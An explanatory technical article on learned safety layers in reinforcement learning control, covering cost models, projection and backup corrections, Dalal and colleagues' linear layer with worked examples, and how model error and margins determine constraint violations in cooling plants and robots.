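# Learned safety layers in reinforcement learning, and how safety depends on their accuracy

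## What a learned safety layer does

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the controller so that later scores are higher. A bad action does no damage in a simulator, but it can break real equipment such as a chiller plant or a robot arm. A safety layer sits between the controller and the machine, checks each action before it takes effect, and changes any action that it predicts would break a constraint. In a learned safety layer, a model fitted to data makes that prediction. Control engineers call a safety layer a safety filter, whether or not it involves learning.

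In a hypothetical server hall, the air must not exceed 27 °C. Every five minutes, a controller reads the sensors and sets the fan speed. The readings are the state, the fan setting is the action, and the rule that turns a state into an action is the policy, usually a neural network. Each step is scored by a reward, which here is the negative of the electricity used. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. Because this reward counts electricity but not heat, training pushes the policy towards slow fan speeds.

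Suppose the policy proposes cutting fan speed in the server hall by 20 percentage points. The layer passes this proposed action and the state to its cost model, a learned function that predicts the cost of an action in a state. Cost is a number that scores how unsafe a step is. In some tasks it is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one. In the server hall it is the next value of a safety signal, a measured quantity that must stay within a limit. Here the signal is temperature and the limit is 27 °C. The model predicts 26.2 °C with no cut, plus 0.05 °C for every point of fan speed removed, so a 20-point cut would give 27.2 °C. The largest cut that keeps the prediction within the limit is 16 points, so the layer sends that corrected action to the plant (the equipment under control). Five minutes later the sensors return the true temperature. If it is above 27 °C, the step counts as a violation,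 whatever the model predicted.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that DeepMind, Google and the building-management firm Trane ran at two sites, a university campus and a mixed commercial building. Its state was 50 sensor readings, and its action was a list of 12 setpoints and on-off switches. It had to respect 59 constraints on the actions and 24 on later sensor readings. The controller can enforce a constraint on an action, such as a maximum setpoint, by never generating a setpoint above it, but it needs a forecast to enforce a constraint on the water temperature 15 minutes from now.

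### A limit on every step or on the total

"Safe" has two common meanings in this literature, and they come apart badly. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out both. One puts a budget $d$ on the expected total cost of a whole run:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right] \le d,$$

where $C$ is the cost of moving from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ by action $a_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. The other requires $C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \le w$ at every step, with $w$ the limit.

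Suppose each overheated step in the server hall scores 1, with no discounting, and the budget allows an expected total of 2 per run of 100 steps. A policy that keeps the hall cool in 99 runs out of 100 but overheats it for all 100 steps of the remaining run has an expected total of 0.01 × 100 = 1. That is half the budget, even though the policy breaks the temperature limit 100 times in a row in that run. A policy that overheats the hall for exactly one step in every run also scores 1, so both are equally within the budget. The two definitions agree only when the budget is zero.

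Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write that a designer who uses the budget trades strict guarantees for average or probabilistic ones. Safety layers are meant for applications where these weaker guarantees aren't enough, though for some purposes they are. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, had data-centre cooling and robots in mind, and chose not to use an earlier budget-style algorithm because it satisfied constraints only in expectation.

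An alternative to a safety layer is to put a penalty in the reward, but the resulting behavior depends heavily on the penalty's size. In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target without touching an obstacle, and varied only the penalty for a collision. At −20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle, because its best strategy was to rush to the target for the bonus and risk a collision, which started a new episode. At −1000, it stayed near its starting pose and ignored the target. It earned similar rewards at −100 and −200, but collided half as often at −200. At every setting, the arm could learn from the penalty only by colliding.

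For cooling, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that correcting the policy's actions, combined with pretraining by imitation, led to far fewer thermal violations than reward penalties did. Pretraining would presumably help on its own, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of correcting actions. The survey also notes that evidence from deployed systems lags well behind the algorithms.

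### Prediction and correction

A learned safety layer predicts the cost of a proposed action and, if the prediction is over the limit, searches for another action. Either step can fail on its own. The search may find no replacement, or take too long for the system being controlled, even when the cost model is exact. If the model is wrong, the search returns the wrong action even when the search itself works perfectly.

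The chiller controller predicted each constrained reading with an ensemble, a set of neural networks with the same design but different random starting weights. It accepted an action only if $\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$ for each reading, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions, $u$ is the limit, and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. Disagreement among the networks increased $\sigma$, so an action they disagreed about needed a lower mean prediction to pass.

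Correction comes in several forms. The server-hall example used projection, which replaces the proposed action $a_{\text{prop}}$ by the nearest one that satisfies the constraints:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \|a - a_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat c(s,a) \le \text{limit},$$

where $\hat c$ is the cost model. Projection keeps as much as it can of what the policy proposed, which is why it is popular; *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), for example, proposes it for temperature and power limits in data centres. The price is where the corrected actions end up. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that projection piles them up on the boundary of the safe region, which is the worst place to be if the cost model reads slightly low. Nor does the projection always come out right. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building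 HVAC Control* (2026) warns that a projection layer gives no hard guarantee without a fallback, and cites a power-system case where the voltage still missed its constraint by up to 0.0104 of the nominal value. That is small against an operating band of ±5 per cent, but it isn't zero.

A layer can instead resample the action. Many policies output a probability distribution over actions, and the layer can keep sampling from it until an action passes the check. Zhao and colleagues describe a method of this type in which the check is a safety critic, a learned function that predicts the chance of a future violation. Every action that passes is one the policy might have produced anyway. Resampling can be slow, though. If only one draw in a thousand is acceptable, the layer needs a thousand draws on average, and this number grows as the policy gets worse. Krasowski and colleagues cover a cruder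 variant that picks at random from all the actions known to be safe, regardless of the policy's output.

The remaining option is to hand control from the policy to a backup policy, normally a conservative one. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the chiller controller returned control to the plant's existing rule-based program whenever it had no safe action left. Schoellig and colleagues describe a layer that simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy. If the backup could still keep the plant within its limits, the proposed action goes through; if not, the backup takes over at once. The layer looks ahead because a state can satisfy every constraint and still leave no way to avoid a violation a few steps later. Handing over control costs money because a conservative backup runs the plant less efficiently, and Dalal and colleagues present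 their own layer partly as a way to make such takeovers rarer.

The backup can itself be a learned policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) trained both the backup and the function that decides when to call it, on simulated tasks with more than 40 continuous observations. Exact methods can't handle these tasks because they stop scaling at about six observations. Violations during training became much less frequent, although this reduction was not formally guaranteed.

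The best correction for performance seems to depend on the task. Krasowski and colleagues compared the options on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, and found that replacing unsafe actions outright did better on average than projecting them. All the methods were safe in those tests, but they checked actions against a trustworthy model of the system, which a learned layer doesn't have.

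### Lists and continua

Correction is easy if a controller can only choose to run zero, one, two or three chillers. The layer runs the cost model on all four options, removes the ones it predicts to be unsafe, and lets the policy choose among the rest. If the policy outputs probabilities, the layer sets those of the removed options to zero and rescales the others to sum to one. Dalal and colleagues note that a classifier trained on old logs is enough to decide which options to remove.

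A fan speed can take any value in a range, so a controller can't score every possible action. One solution is to limit each setting to a few values, but ten values for each of 12 settings still give 10¹² combinations, far too many to score in real time. Luo and colleagues used the constraints on actions to prune these combinations one setting at a time, and kept at most 100,000 candidates, which the controller had to score within about a minute. This worked, but the search can only find actions that are among the candidates.

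Restricting the form of the cost model can make the correction easier to compute. If the predicted cost is linear in the action, as in the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, each constraint has a flat boundary, and when there is only one constraint, a short formula gives the nearest acceptable action. With an unrestricted neural network, the acceptable region can have any shape, including one with holes, and a numerical search may settle on an action that is not the nearest one or not acceptable. A designer may therefore accept a less accurate cost model to get a correction that can be computed in time.

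### Constraints from an engineer and constraints from data

OptLayer is the clearest example of a layer with no learned constraints. Pham and colleagues used it on a six-joint industrial arm. The action was the change in each joint angle over the next tenth of a second, and every constraint was an inequality on that change. For example, a joint at angle $\theta$ with an upper stop at $\theta_{\max}$ could move by at most $\theta_{\max} - \theta$. They derived the torque limits from the arm's equations of motion. To prevent collisions, they lowered the limit on the arm's approach speed as it neared an obstacle, and required it to back away once it was closer than a set minimum distance.

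The layer enforced 36 joint constraints, mostly taken from the standard description files that robot manufacturers publish, and 20 collision constraints. At each step it found the nearest permitted action by solving a quadratic program (minimizing a squared distance under linear constraints), which added about 4 milliseconds to a 60-millisecond step. Over 7,000 simulated episodes, the arm without the layer learned to reach but not to avoid collisions, while the arm with the layer never collided. The team then trained a real arm for six hours on a simpler task with a cake as the obstacle, and the cake was still intact at the end.

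An engineer can do the same for cooling. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) describes using thermodynamic models as the safety layer, again with a quadratic program to find the correction. But an old building, unlike a robot arm, usually doesn't come with a specification. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their plants, and they observe that the effort of building a physical model is hard to justify for many older sites. Even stating the constraints was slow, because facility managers had never had to write them down. Pham's team also concedes that hand-written constraints are hard to formulate when the dynamics are uncertain, and that a collision constraint may depend on how accurately a camera locates the obstacle.

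Learning the constraints from logs removes most of that work, but safety then depends on how wrong the fitted model can be, and for which actions, before the layer lets a violation through. Krasowski and colleagues use the word "provably" only for layers whose model covers everything the real system might do. They put the layer of Dalal's team in a weaker class, where an unsafe action will occasionally get through. Luo and colleagues likewise say that their controller respects the limits on sensor readings "if our observation constraint prediction model is correct".

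At first, the networks' predictions often did not change when the engineers varied the actions. The historical data came from the rule-based program, which made many of the same choices repeatedly, so the networks could predict the readings well from the state alone, and their error on the logs was low. A model like that predicts the same result for every candidate action, so a safety layer built on it cannot tell a safe action from a dangerous one. The team found the fault by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted response with what cooling experts expected. They then removed inputs from the networks until the predictions responded to the actions, and accepted a higher average error on some predictions. In the live trials, the controller used 9 and 13 per cent less energy than the rule-based program and kept within its limits most of the time, about as often as the program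 did.

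## Training the linear layer and correcting an action

The chiller networks' predictions could fail to depend on the action because nothing in the networks' design tied the two together. Four years earlier, Dalal and colleagues had built a safety layer on a more restricted model, in which the predicted change in a safety signal is proportional to the action. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) credits them with the first safety layer for continuous actions, though OptLayer was slightly older, and reports that such layers have since been widely used in power systems. OptLayer used hand-written constraints, while Dalal's team fitted theirs to recorded data.

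### The model and its data

Let $c_i(s)$ be the reading of safety signal $i$ in state $s$. The model predicts the reading in the next state, $s'$, as

$$c_i(s') \approx c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a.$$

The action $a$ and $g_i(s)$ are lists of numbers of the same length, and $g_i(s)^\top a$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Each entry of $g_i(s)$ is a sensitivity, the amount by which the signal rises when the matching entry of the action increases by one unit.

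A neural network computes the sensitivities from the state, so they can differ between states. For example, an extra point of fan speed might cool a full server hall more than a half-empty one. Within any one state the sensitivities are fixed, so the model is linear in the action, meaning that doubling the action doubles the predicted change. The server-hall model also had a fixed sensitivity, but it started from a forecast of the temperature with no cut. Dalal's model starts from the current reading, so it has no term for drift, the change that happens even when the action is zero.

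To train the network, the team minimized the squared error of the prediction over a set $D$ of recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the state that followed:

$$\min_{w_i} \sum_{(s,a,s') \in D} \Big( c_i(s') - \big( c_i(s) + g(s; w_i)^\top a \big) \Big)^2,$$

where $w_i$ are the weights of the network for signal $i$. Suppose a signal rose from 0.50 to 0.62 after the action (0.5, 0.1), and the network's sensitivities for that state were (0.2, 0.1). The predicted rise is 0.11, the measured rise is 0.12, and the transition adds 0.01² = 0.0001 to the loss. Many other pairs of sensitivities would fit this one transition just as well. To tell them apart, the network needs to see different actions in similar states.

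Random actions give the training data variety. For each task, the team ran 1,000 episodes that began at a random position and took a random action at every step, until time ran out or the agent broke a constraint. The random data also supported the team's argument that the model could learn from a real plant's logs. Dalal's model needs only single transitions, however they were produced. Earlier methods for learning safely from logs required a mathematical description of the policy that had produced them, which is rarely available for a plant run by operators and layers of old software.

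Each signal had its own network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons. Changing the architecture had little effect on safety, while changing the data had more. The team also noticed that a lower regression error did not necessarily make the layer safer.

They trained the networks once, before reinforcement learning began, and found no benefit in training them further. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for comparing safe driving methods, instead trains the same linear model alongside the policy, because the policy may visit states that differ from those in the earlier data. Each choice probably suits its task. Random episodes can cover most of a small box, but a car that has learned to drive well reaches situations that it would never reach by steering at random.

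### The smallest correction

At each step, the layer looks for the action closest to the proposed one, $a_{\text{prop}}$, that keeps every predicted signal within its limit $C_i$:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\|a - a_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i(s) + g_i(s)^\top a \le C_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, K.$$

This is projection with the linear model instead of a general cost model. Because the model is linear, the problem is a quadratic program, and it has exactly one solution if at least one action satisfies all $K$ constraints.

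With a single constraint, the acceptable actions lie on one side of a flat boundary, which is a line if the action has two entries and a plane if it has three. The shortest path from the proposed action to this boundary is perpendicular to it, and so is the vector $g$. The corrected action therefore has the form $a_{\text{prop}} - \lambda g$, where $\lambda$ is just large enough for the action to reach the boundary.

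The same result follows from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for the best solution under constraints. Dropping the index $i$, the first step is to add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$L(a, \lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|a - a_{\text{prop}}\|^2 + \lambda \big( c(s) + g^\top a - C \big).$$

At the best action, the derivative of $L$ with respect to $a$ is zero, which gives

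$$a^* - a_{\text{prop}} + \lambda g = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad a^* = a_{\text{prop}} - \lambda g.$$

The conditions also require $\lambda \big( c(s) + g^\top a^* - C \big) = 0$. Either the multiplier is zero, or the prediction for the corrected action lies exactly at the limit. If the proposed action already satisfies the constraint, $\lambda = 0$ works and the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise $\lambda$ must be positive, and putting $a_{\text{prop}} - \lambda g$ into the constraint gives

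$$c(s) + g^\top a_{\text{prop}} - \lambda\, g^\top g = C.$$

Solving for $\lambda$, and writing $[x]^+$ for the larger of $x$ and zero, covers both cases in one formula:

$$\lambda = \left[ \frac{c(s) + g^\top a_{\text{prop}} - C}{g^\top g} \right]^+, \qquad a^* = a_{\text{prop}} - \lambda g.$$

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action is predicted to exceed the limit. The denominator is the squared length of $g$.

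For example, suppose a signal is at 0.80 and its limit is 0.90, with $g = (0.2, 0.1)$ and a proposed action of (1.0, 0.5). The predicted signal is 0.80 + 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.05, which is 0.15 over the limit. The squared length of $g$ is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, so the multiplier is 0.15 / 0.05 = 3. The corrected action is (1.0 − 3 × 0.2, 0.5 − 3 × 0.1) = (0.4, 0.2), and the new prediction is 0.80 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.90.

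The correction moves the action a distance of 0.67. Changing only the first entry would also reach the limit, at (0.25, 0.5), but would move the action 0.75. Changing only the second would move it 1.5, to (1.0, −1.0). The formula changes both entries, and makes the larger change to the one the signal is more sensitive to.

In this example the corrected action is a scaled-down copy of the proposed one only because the proposed action was a multiple of $g$. If the policy had proposed (1.0, −0.5), the prediction would have been 0.95, the multiplier 1, and the corrected action (0.8, −0.6). The second entry moves further from zero because the smallest correction can include a stronger push in a helpful direction.

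The length of the correction is the predicted excess divided by the length of $g$. When an action barely affects the signal, $g$ is short and the correction becomes very large, possibly larger than the equipment can carry out. If $g$ is zero, the formula divides by zero. *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula with known dynamics and leaves the action unchanged when $g$ is zero.

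The whole layer can be written in three lines of code and takes negligible computing time. This speed matters most in training. In *CALOS*, Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated quadrotor in 4,096 parallel copies of its environment for about a billion time steps. At the roughly 4 milliseconds that OptLayer's solver added to each step, a billion corrections made one after another would take 46 days. The formula also has a derivative almost everywhere, so a training algorithm can pass gradients through the layer to the policy. Gradients can pass through a numerical solver too, but Wang and colleagues point out that every update then involves solving a batch of quadratic programs and differentiating each solution.

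### One active constraint at a time

A constraint is active if it holds the corrected action at its boundary. Dalal and colleagues derive the closed form by assuming that at most one constraint is active at any step. The layer computes a multiplier for every constraint and applies only the correction for the constraint with the largest multiplier. They consider the assumption reasonable for an agent moving among obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is nearest. In a corner, the constraints for two walls can be active at once and the formula corrects for only one of them, although they saw no trouble near corners in their own tasks.

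The rule of taking the largest multiplier can fail even when the stated assumption holds. Suppose the action is a single number and the proposed action would break two limits. Signal A rises by 0.1 per unit of action and is predicted to be 0.1 over its limit, so the action must fall by 1 unit, and the multiplier is 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. Signal B rises by 1 per unit and is predicted to be 2 over its limit, so the action must fall by 2 units, and the multiplier is 2 / 1 = 2. The correct reduction is 2 units, which leaves only B's constraint active. Using the largest multiplier reduces the action by only the 1 unit that A requires, which leaves B over its limit. The published proof misses this case because it assumes that the proposed action already satisfies every inactive constraint. Choosing the constraint that requires the largest change in the action fixes the problem. The two choices agree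 when all the signals are about equally sensitive to the action, as distances to walls tend to be, so the error probably did no harm in Dalal's experiments. It could matter in a plant that measures temperature in degrees and pressure in pascals.

One way to do without the assumption, suggested by Dalal's team, is to try every combination of constraints that might be active, solve each case exactly, and keep the acceptable action closest to the proposal. Cesareo and colleagues do this for their quadrotor, with constraints from known physics. The action there is three torques, so at most three independent constraints can be active together, and five constraints give 1 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 26 combinations to check. The checks can run in parallel, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of constraints, and 20 constraints on the same three torques would give 1,351. *PoSafeNet*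 (2026) instead applies the one-constraint formula to several constraints in sequence.

Another way is to merge the constraints before correcting the action. Dalal's team tried using the smaller of two wall distances as a single signal, with one network. In a rough test on their simplest task, this worked about as well as two separate signals. They left open whether it would work for more than a few constraints.

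Wang and colleagues merge constraints with a formula. Let $h_i$ be a number that is positive when constraint $i$ holds, such as the distance to wall $i$. Their merged value is

$$h = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \sum_{i} e^{-\kappa h_i},$$

a smooth approximation to the smallest $h_i$, where $\kappa$ sets how close the approximation is. With $\kappa = 10$ and walls at distances 0.30 and 0.80, it gives 0.299. With both walls at 0.30, it gives 0.231. The merged value is never larger than the true minimum, so keeping it positive keeps every constraint satisfied. The price is some unnecessary caution where several constraints are close at once. For $I$ constraints the gap is at most $(\ln I)/\kappa$, so a larger $\kappa$ narrows it.

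The driving tasks in SafeRL-Kit have a single combined cost signal, so the closed-form solution needs no assumption about which constraint is active.

### The case against a network of state and action

A more obvious cost model is a neural network that takes both the state and the action and predicts the next signal directly. It could represent curved effects that a linear model can't. Dalal's team tried this first. To find a correction, they replaced the constraints with penalties and minimized

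$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|a - a_{\text{prop}}\|^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lambda_i \big[ \hat c_i(s,a) - C_i \big]^+$$

by gradient descent, repeatedly moving the action a small step in the direction that lowers the total. Here $\hat c_i$ is the network's prediction, and the $\lambda_i$ are fixed weights that a designer has to choose.

They report that this turned unsafe actions into safe ones, but they had practical objections to it. The layer has to run an optimization for every action, which is slow and awkward to build into a policy network. A signal may respond far more strongly to one entry of the action than to another, so the gradients differ by orders of magnitude and the search becomes unstable without a carefully chosen step size. The search may also stop at an action that is only locally optimal, and each constraint adds a weight to tune. These objections don't imply that the linear model predicts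 better, and the paper has no measured comparison between the two.

Later work has returned to the richer network, which takes both the state and the action as input. The Unrolling Safety Layer, which *GUARD* (2023) includes in its benchmark of safe learning methods, corrects an action by taking gradient steps on such a learned function. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) avoids the repeated steps. Its network scores how likely a four-legged robot is to stay on its feet over the next half second. The method computes the slope of that score at the proposed action, treats the score as a straight line with that slope, and solves for the correction with the one-constraint formula.

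This approach addresses most of the objections raised in 2018. It needs a single derivative instead of a search, and the linear problem has one exact solution. The slope can also depend on the proposed action, whereas Dalal's model uses the same sensitivities for a gentle action and a violent one. But the linear approximation is only accurate near the proposed action, and Ju and colleagues acknowledge that the error grows with the size of the correction. Partly for this reason, they train the policy to propose actions that need little correction.

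The formula used by Ju and colleagues also has an extra term in the denominator, which grows when the networks in an ensemble disagree. If that term were 0.05 in the worked example above, the multiplier would fall from 3 to 1.5, and the corrected action of (0.7, 0.35) would still give a prediction of 0.975, above the limit. Disagreement therefore weakens the correction, whereas in the chiller controller it made the check stricter. Ju and colleagues partly compensate by basing the safety score on the more pessimistic members of the ensemble. In simulation, their robot fell less often than robots trained without a safety layer or with another learned one, but they did not compare it with the linear layer of Dalal's team.

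### The Ball and Spaceship experiments

Dalal and colleagues tested their layer on four simulated tasks. In the Ball tasks, the policy sets the velocity of a ball that has to follow a target, which jumps to a random place every two seconds. In the Spaceship tasks, the policy sets the thrust of two engines to bring a ship to a fixed target.

| Task | Action | Safe region | Margin | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
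| Ball-1D | velocity along a line | an interval of length 1 | 0.1 | 30 s |
| Ball-3D | velocity in three directions | a cube with sides of length 1 | 0.1 | 30 s |
| Spaceship-Corridor | thrust in two directions | between two parallel walls, 1 apart | 0.05 | 15 s |
| Spaceship-Arena | thrust in two directions | a diamond with four walls | 0.05 | 45 s |

The safety signals were the distances to the walls. The margin is the distance between the true limit and the stricter limit given to the layer. In Ball-1D, the layer began to correct the ball at 0.1 and 0.9, while a violation happened only at 0 and 1. In three dimensions, the inner cube has sides of 0.8 and a volume of 0.8³ = 0.512, so the margin takes up almost half the box. The margin barely hindered the policy, because the target always appeared between 0.2 and 0.8 in each direction.

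The team trained policies with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. They compared DDPG alone, DDPG with a reward penalty near the walls, and DDPG with the safety layer, running each version 10 times per task with different random seeds. After every training episode, they ran an evaluation episode and recorded whether it ended in a violation.

With the safety layer, no evaluation episode ended in a violation, for any seed in any of the four tasks. With reward penalties, a substantial share of episodes did, even though the team had tried six widths for the penalty zone, from 0.08 to 0.23, and chosen the best for each task. The best width was different for each task, with no clear trend that would help a designer choose one in advance.

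The comparison puts penalties at a slight disadvantage because the team varied the width of the zone but not the size of the penalty, which stayed at −1 in the Ball tasks and −1000 in the Spaceship tasks. The size mattered a lot for the arm in Pham's tests, so a better-chosen penalty might have reduced the violations, but the policy would still have had to hit some walls to learn from it.

The count of zero violations covers the evaluation episodes, not the 1,000 random episodes that produced the training data, any of which could end in a collision with a wall. In a real plant, this data would have to come from existing logs or another safe source.

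The layer also made learning faster. In Ball-1D, DDPG reached a reasonable score on its own, but in Ball-3D only its best runs did. Penalties helped in both tasks, but the layer gave the highest scores and reached them soonest. In the Spaceship tasks, only the version with the layer learned to reach the target. Adding penalties made results worse in those tasks, with strongly negative scores.

The layer sped up learning partly because of the tasks' rules. Touching a wall ended the episode, and the ship earned its 1,000 points only at the target. Without the layer, an untrained policy kept hitting walls and restarting far from the target, so it rarely found the target by chance. The layer let the ship wander until it found the target. If hitting a wall had delayed the ship without ending the episode, the layer would presumably have sped up learning by less.

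The team also recorded videos in which the ball and the ship turned redder as the multiplier grew. In the Spaceship-Corridor video, the red appeared less often as training went on because the policy was learning to avoid the walls by itself, so the layer had less to correct.

### Conditions that favoured the layer

These results come from tasks that suited the method well. The physics was smooth, so a small change in the action caused a small change in the distance to a wall. The fit was especially close in the Ball tasks, where the action is a velocity and the distance covered in one step is nearly proportional to it, as the model assumes. Dalal and colleagues chose the Ball tasks to represent processes such as heat transfer, and the Spaceship tasks to represent pumping water or moving a robot arm, where the action is a force and the object has inertia. The analogy is sensible, but the paper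 includes no test on a real cooling system or arm.

The effects of actions were also short-lived. A layer that predicts only one step ahead can help only if the next action, or the next few, can still prevent a violation. The team acknowledges that keeping every step safe may be impossible in general, because some actions have consequences far in the future. In their tasks, a ball or a ship approaching a wall could still turn away. The margin gave the ship time to turn despite its inertia, and the team suggests a similar margin for a data centre, where the layer's temperature limit can be set below the operator's. The tasks also had few walls, and the agent was rarely close to more than one.

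In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021) applied the same model, loss and 10-neuron networks to a harder task, in which three agents must cross a plane to their targets without colliding. Each agent is an obstacle for the other two, so the team dropped the one-constraint assumption and used a numerical solver. The agents did not collide in training or testing when they started from safe positions and nothing disturbed them. But when the team started them in unsafe positions or added random disturbances after each step, the solver often found no action that satisfied all the constraints, and the agents collided many times.

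## How an error in the layer becomes a violation

A safety layer's guarantee concerns its own prediction: the predicted cost of the corrected action is within the limit. The true cost also depends on the prediction error at that action. Let $c(s,a)$ be the true next value of the signal and $\hat c(s,a)$ the predicted one. The error is

$$e(s,a) = c(s,a) - \hat c(s,a),$$

which is positive when the model underestimates. If the true limit is $C$ and the margin is $m$, the layer enforces $\hat c(s,a^*) \le C - m$, and therefore

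$$c(s,a^*) = \hat c(s,a^*) + e(s,a^*) \le C - m + e(s,a^*).$$

An error no larger than the margin $m$ can't cause a violation. When the layer corrects an action, the predicted value is exactly $C - m$, so any error larger than $m$ causes a violation. When an action passes unchanged, the predicted value is usually below $C - m$, so only a larger error causes a violation.

In the earlier example, the signal was at 0.80, the limit was 0.90, and the layer returned the action (0.4, 0.2), predicting a signal of 0.90. Suppose the true sensitivities are (0.25, 0.1) instead of (0.2, 0.1). The signal then rises to 0.80 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.92, which is a violation. With a margin of 0.03, the layer limits the predicted signal to 0.87 and returns (0.28, 0.14), and the true signal reaches 0.884, which is below the limit. The prediction error also shrinks, from 0.02 to 0.014, because the error in the sensitivity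 is multiplied by a smaller action.

### Why average error misleads

The training loss averages over all recorded actions and treats overestimates and underestimates alike, but only an underestimate at the one action the layer sends to the plant can cause a violation.

Projection leaves the prediction exactly at the limit, so unless the layer has a margin, a corrected action violates the limit whenever the model underestimates its effect. If the model is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate, half of the corrected steps break the limit, however accurate the model is. A more accurate model breaks it by less, which may be good enough for room temperature but not for a robot next to a wall.

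When Dalal and colleagues collected data by having the agent repeat a single random action for a whole episode, instead of drawing a new one at every step, the networks' average prediction error fell, but the safety layer built on them performed worse. A likely reason is that an action that never changes can be inferred from the ball's current velocity, so the networks could fit the data without learning the action's effect, as the chiller networks did.

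Optimizing over a learned constraint can also steer the solution towards the model's errors. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* that optimization algorithms look for extreme points, so they tend to pick points where the model is wrong in the favourable direction. They searched for the cheapest design of a chemical reactor whose output was at least 50 according to a model fitted to 1,000 simulated runs, then checked each design against the reactor's equations. Their neural network had a mean squared error of 0.060, less than 5 per cent of the variance in the output. Yet none of the four types of model they tested, including the neural network, produced designs that met the true requirement 90 per cent of the time when used alone. The required output lay in roughly the top fifth of the data, so the average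 error was a poor guide to accuracy near the limit.

The team then held back 200 of the runs to measure the errors and set a margin. The new designs met the true requirement at least 90 per cent of the time, although training on less data raised the network's mean squared error to 0.084. On average, the designs were about 7 per cent worse on the objective than those from earlier methods. The effect on a safety layer is probably weaker, because this was a design problem rather than a control problem, and projection finds the nearest action instead of the one that scores best on the objective. But a policy that saves money by running close to a limit will keep proposing actions beyond it.

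### Errors over many steps

Suppose the errors at corrected actions are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. With a margin of $k\sigma$, the chance of a violation at a corrected step is $p = 1 - \Phi(k)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of at least one violation in $n$ such steps is $1 - (1-p)^n$. The last column of the table applies the same margins to the server hall, assuming that $\sigma$ is 0.1 °C. The model predicted 26.2 °C there with no cut in fan speed, plus 0.05 °C per point cut.

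| Margin | Violation at one corrected step | At least one in 100 corrected steps | Largest cut in fan speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | over 99.9% | 16 points |
| 1σ | 15.9% | over 99.9% | 14 points |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 90% | 12 points |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 13% | 10 points |
| 4σ | 0.003% | 0.3% | 8 points |

A 2.3 per cent chance of a violation at each corrected step adds up quickly. At one decision every five minutes, 100 corrected steps take little more than eight hours. Even with a margin of 4σ, the chance of at least one violation reaches 27 per cent after 10,000 corrected steps, or about five weeks.

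The calculation is correct only if the error at one step is independent of the error at the next. Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, warn that this assumption does not hold in general for a robot following a planned path, and that the resulting estimate can be too high or too low. According to *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023), the assumption also makes the estimated chance of a collision approach 100 per cent as the same path is divided into finer steps.

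A learned layer's errors probably persist from one step to the next. A server hall changes little in five minutes, so a model that underestimates the temperature now will probably underestimate it again at the next step. In the extreme case, the same error lasts for all 100 steps. A margin of 2σ then gives a 2.3 per cent chance of any violation, compared with 90 per cent if the errors were independent, but if one step is a violation, all 100 are. The expected number of violations is 2.3 in both cases.

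By Boole's inequality, the chance of at least one violation is at most the sum of the chances at each step, whether or not the errors are independent. At 2σ the sum is more than 100 per cent, so the bound is useless. At 4σ it is 0.32 per cent, almost the same as the figure for independent errors. A designer who can use the wider margin therefore doesn't need to worry much about independence.

Between these extremes, Patil and Tanaka tighten Boole's bound by subtracting the chance that two steps fail together. They compared the bounds with 100,000 simulated runs on each of 100 robot paths. Boole's bound was off by 41 percentage points on average. Subtracting the joint chances for neighbouring steps reduced the average error to 10 points. To do the same for a safety layer, a designer would have to know both how large the model's errors are and how the errors at neighbouring steps are related.

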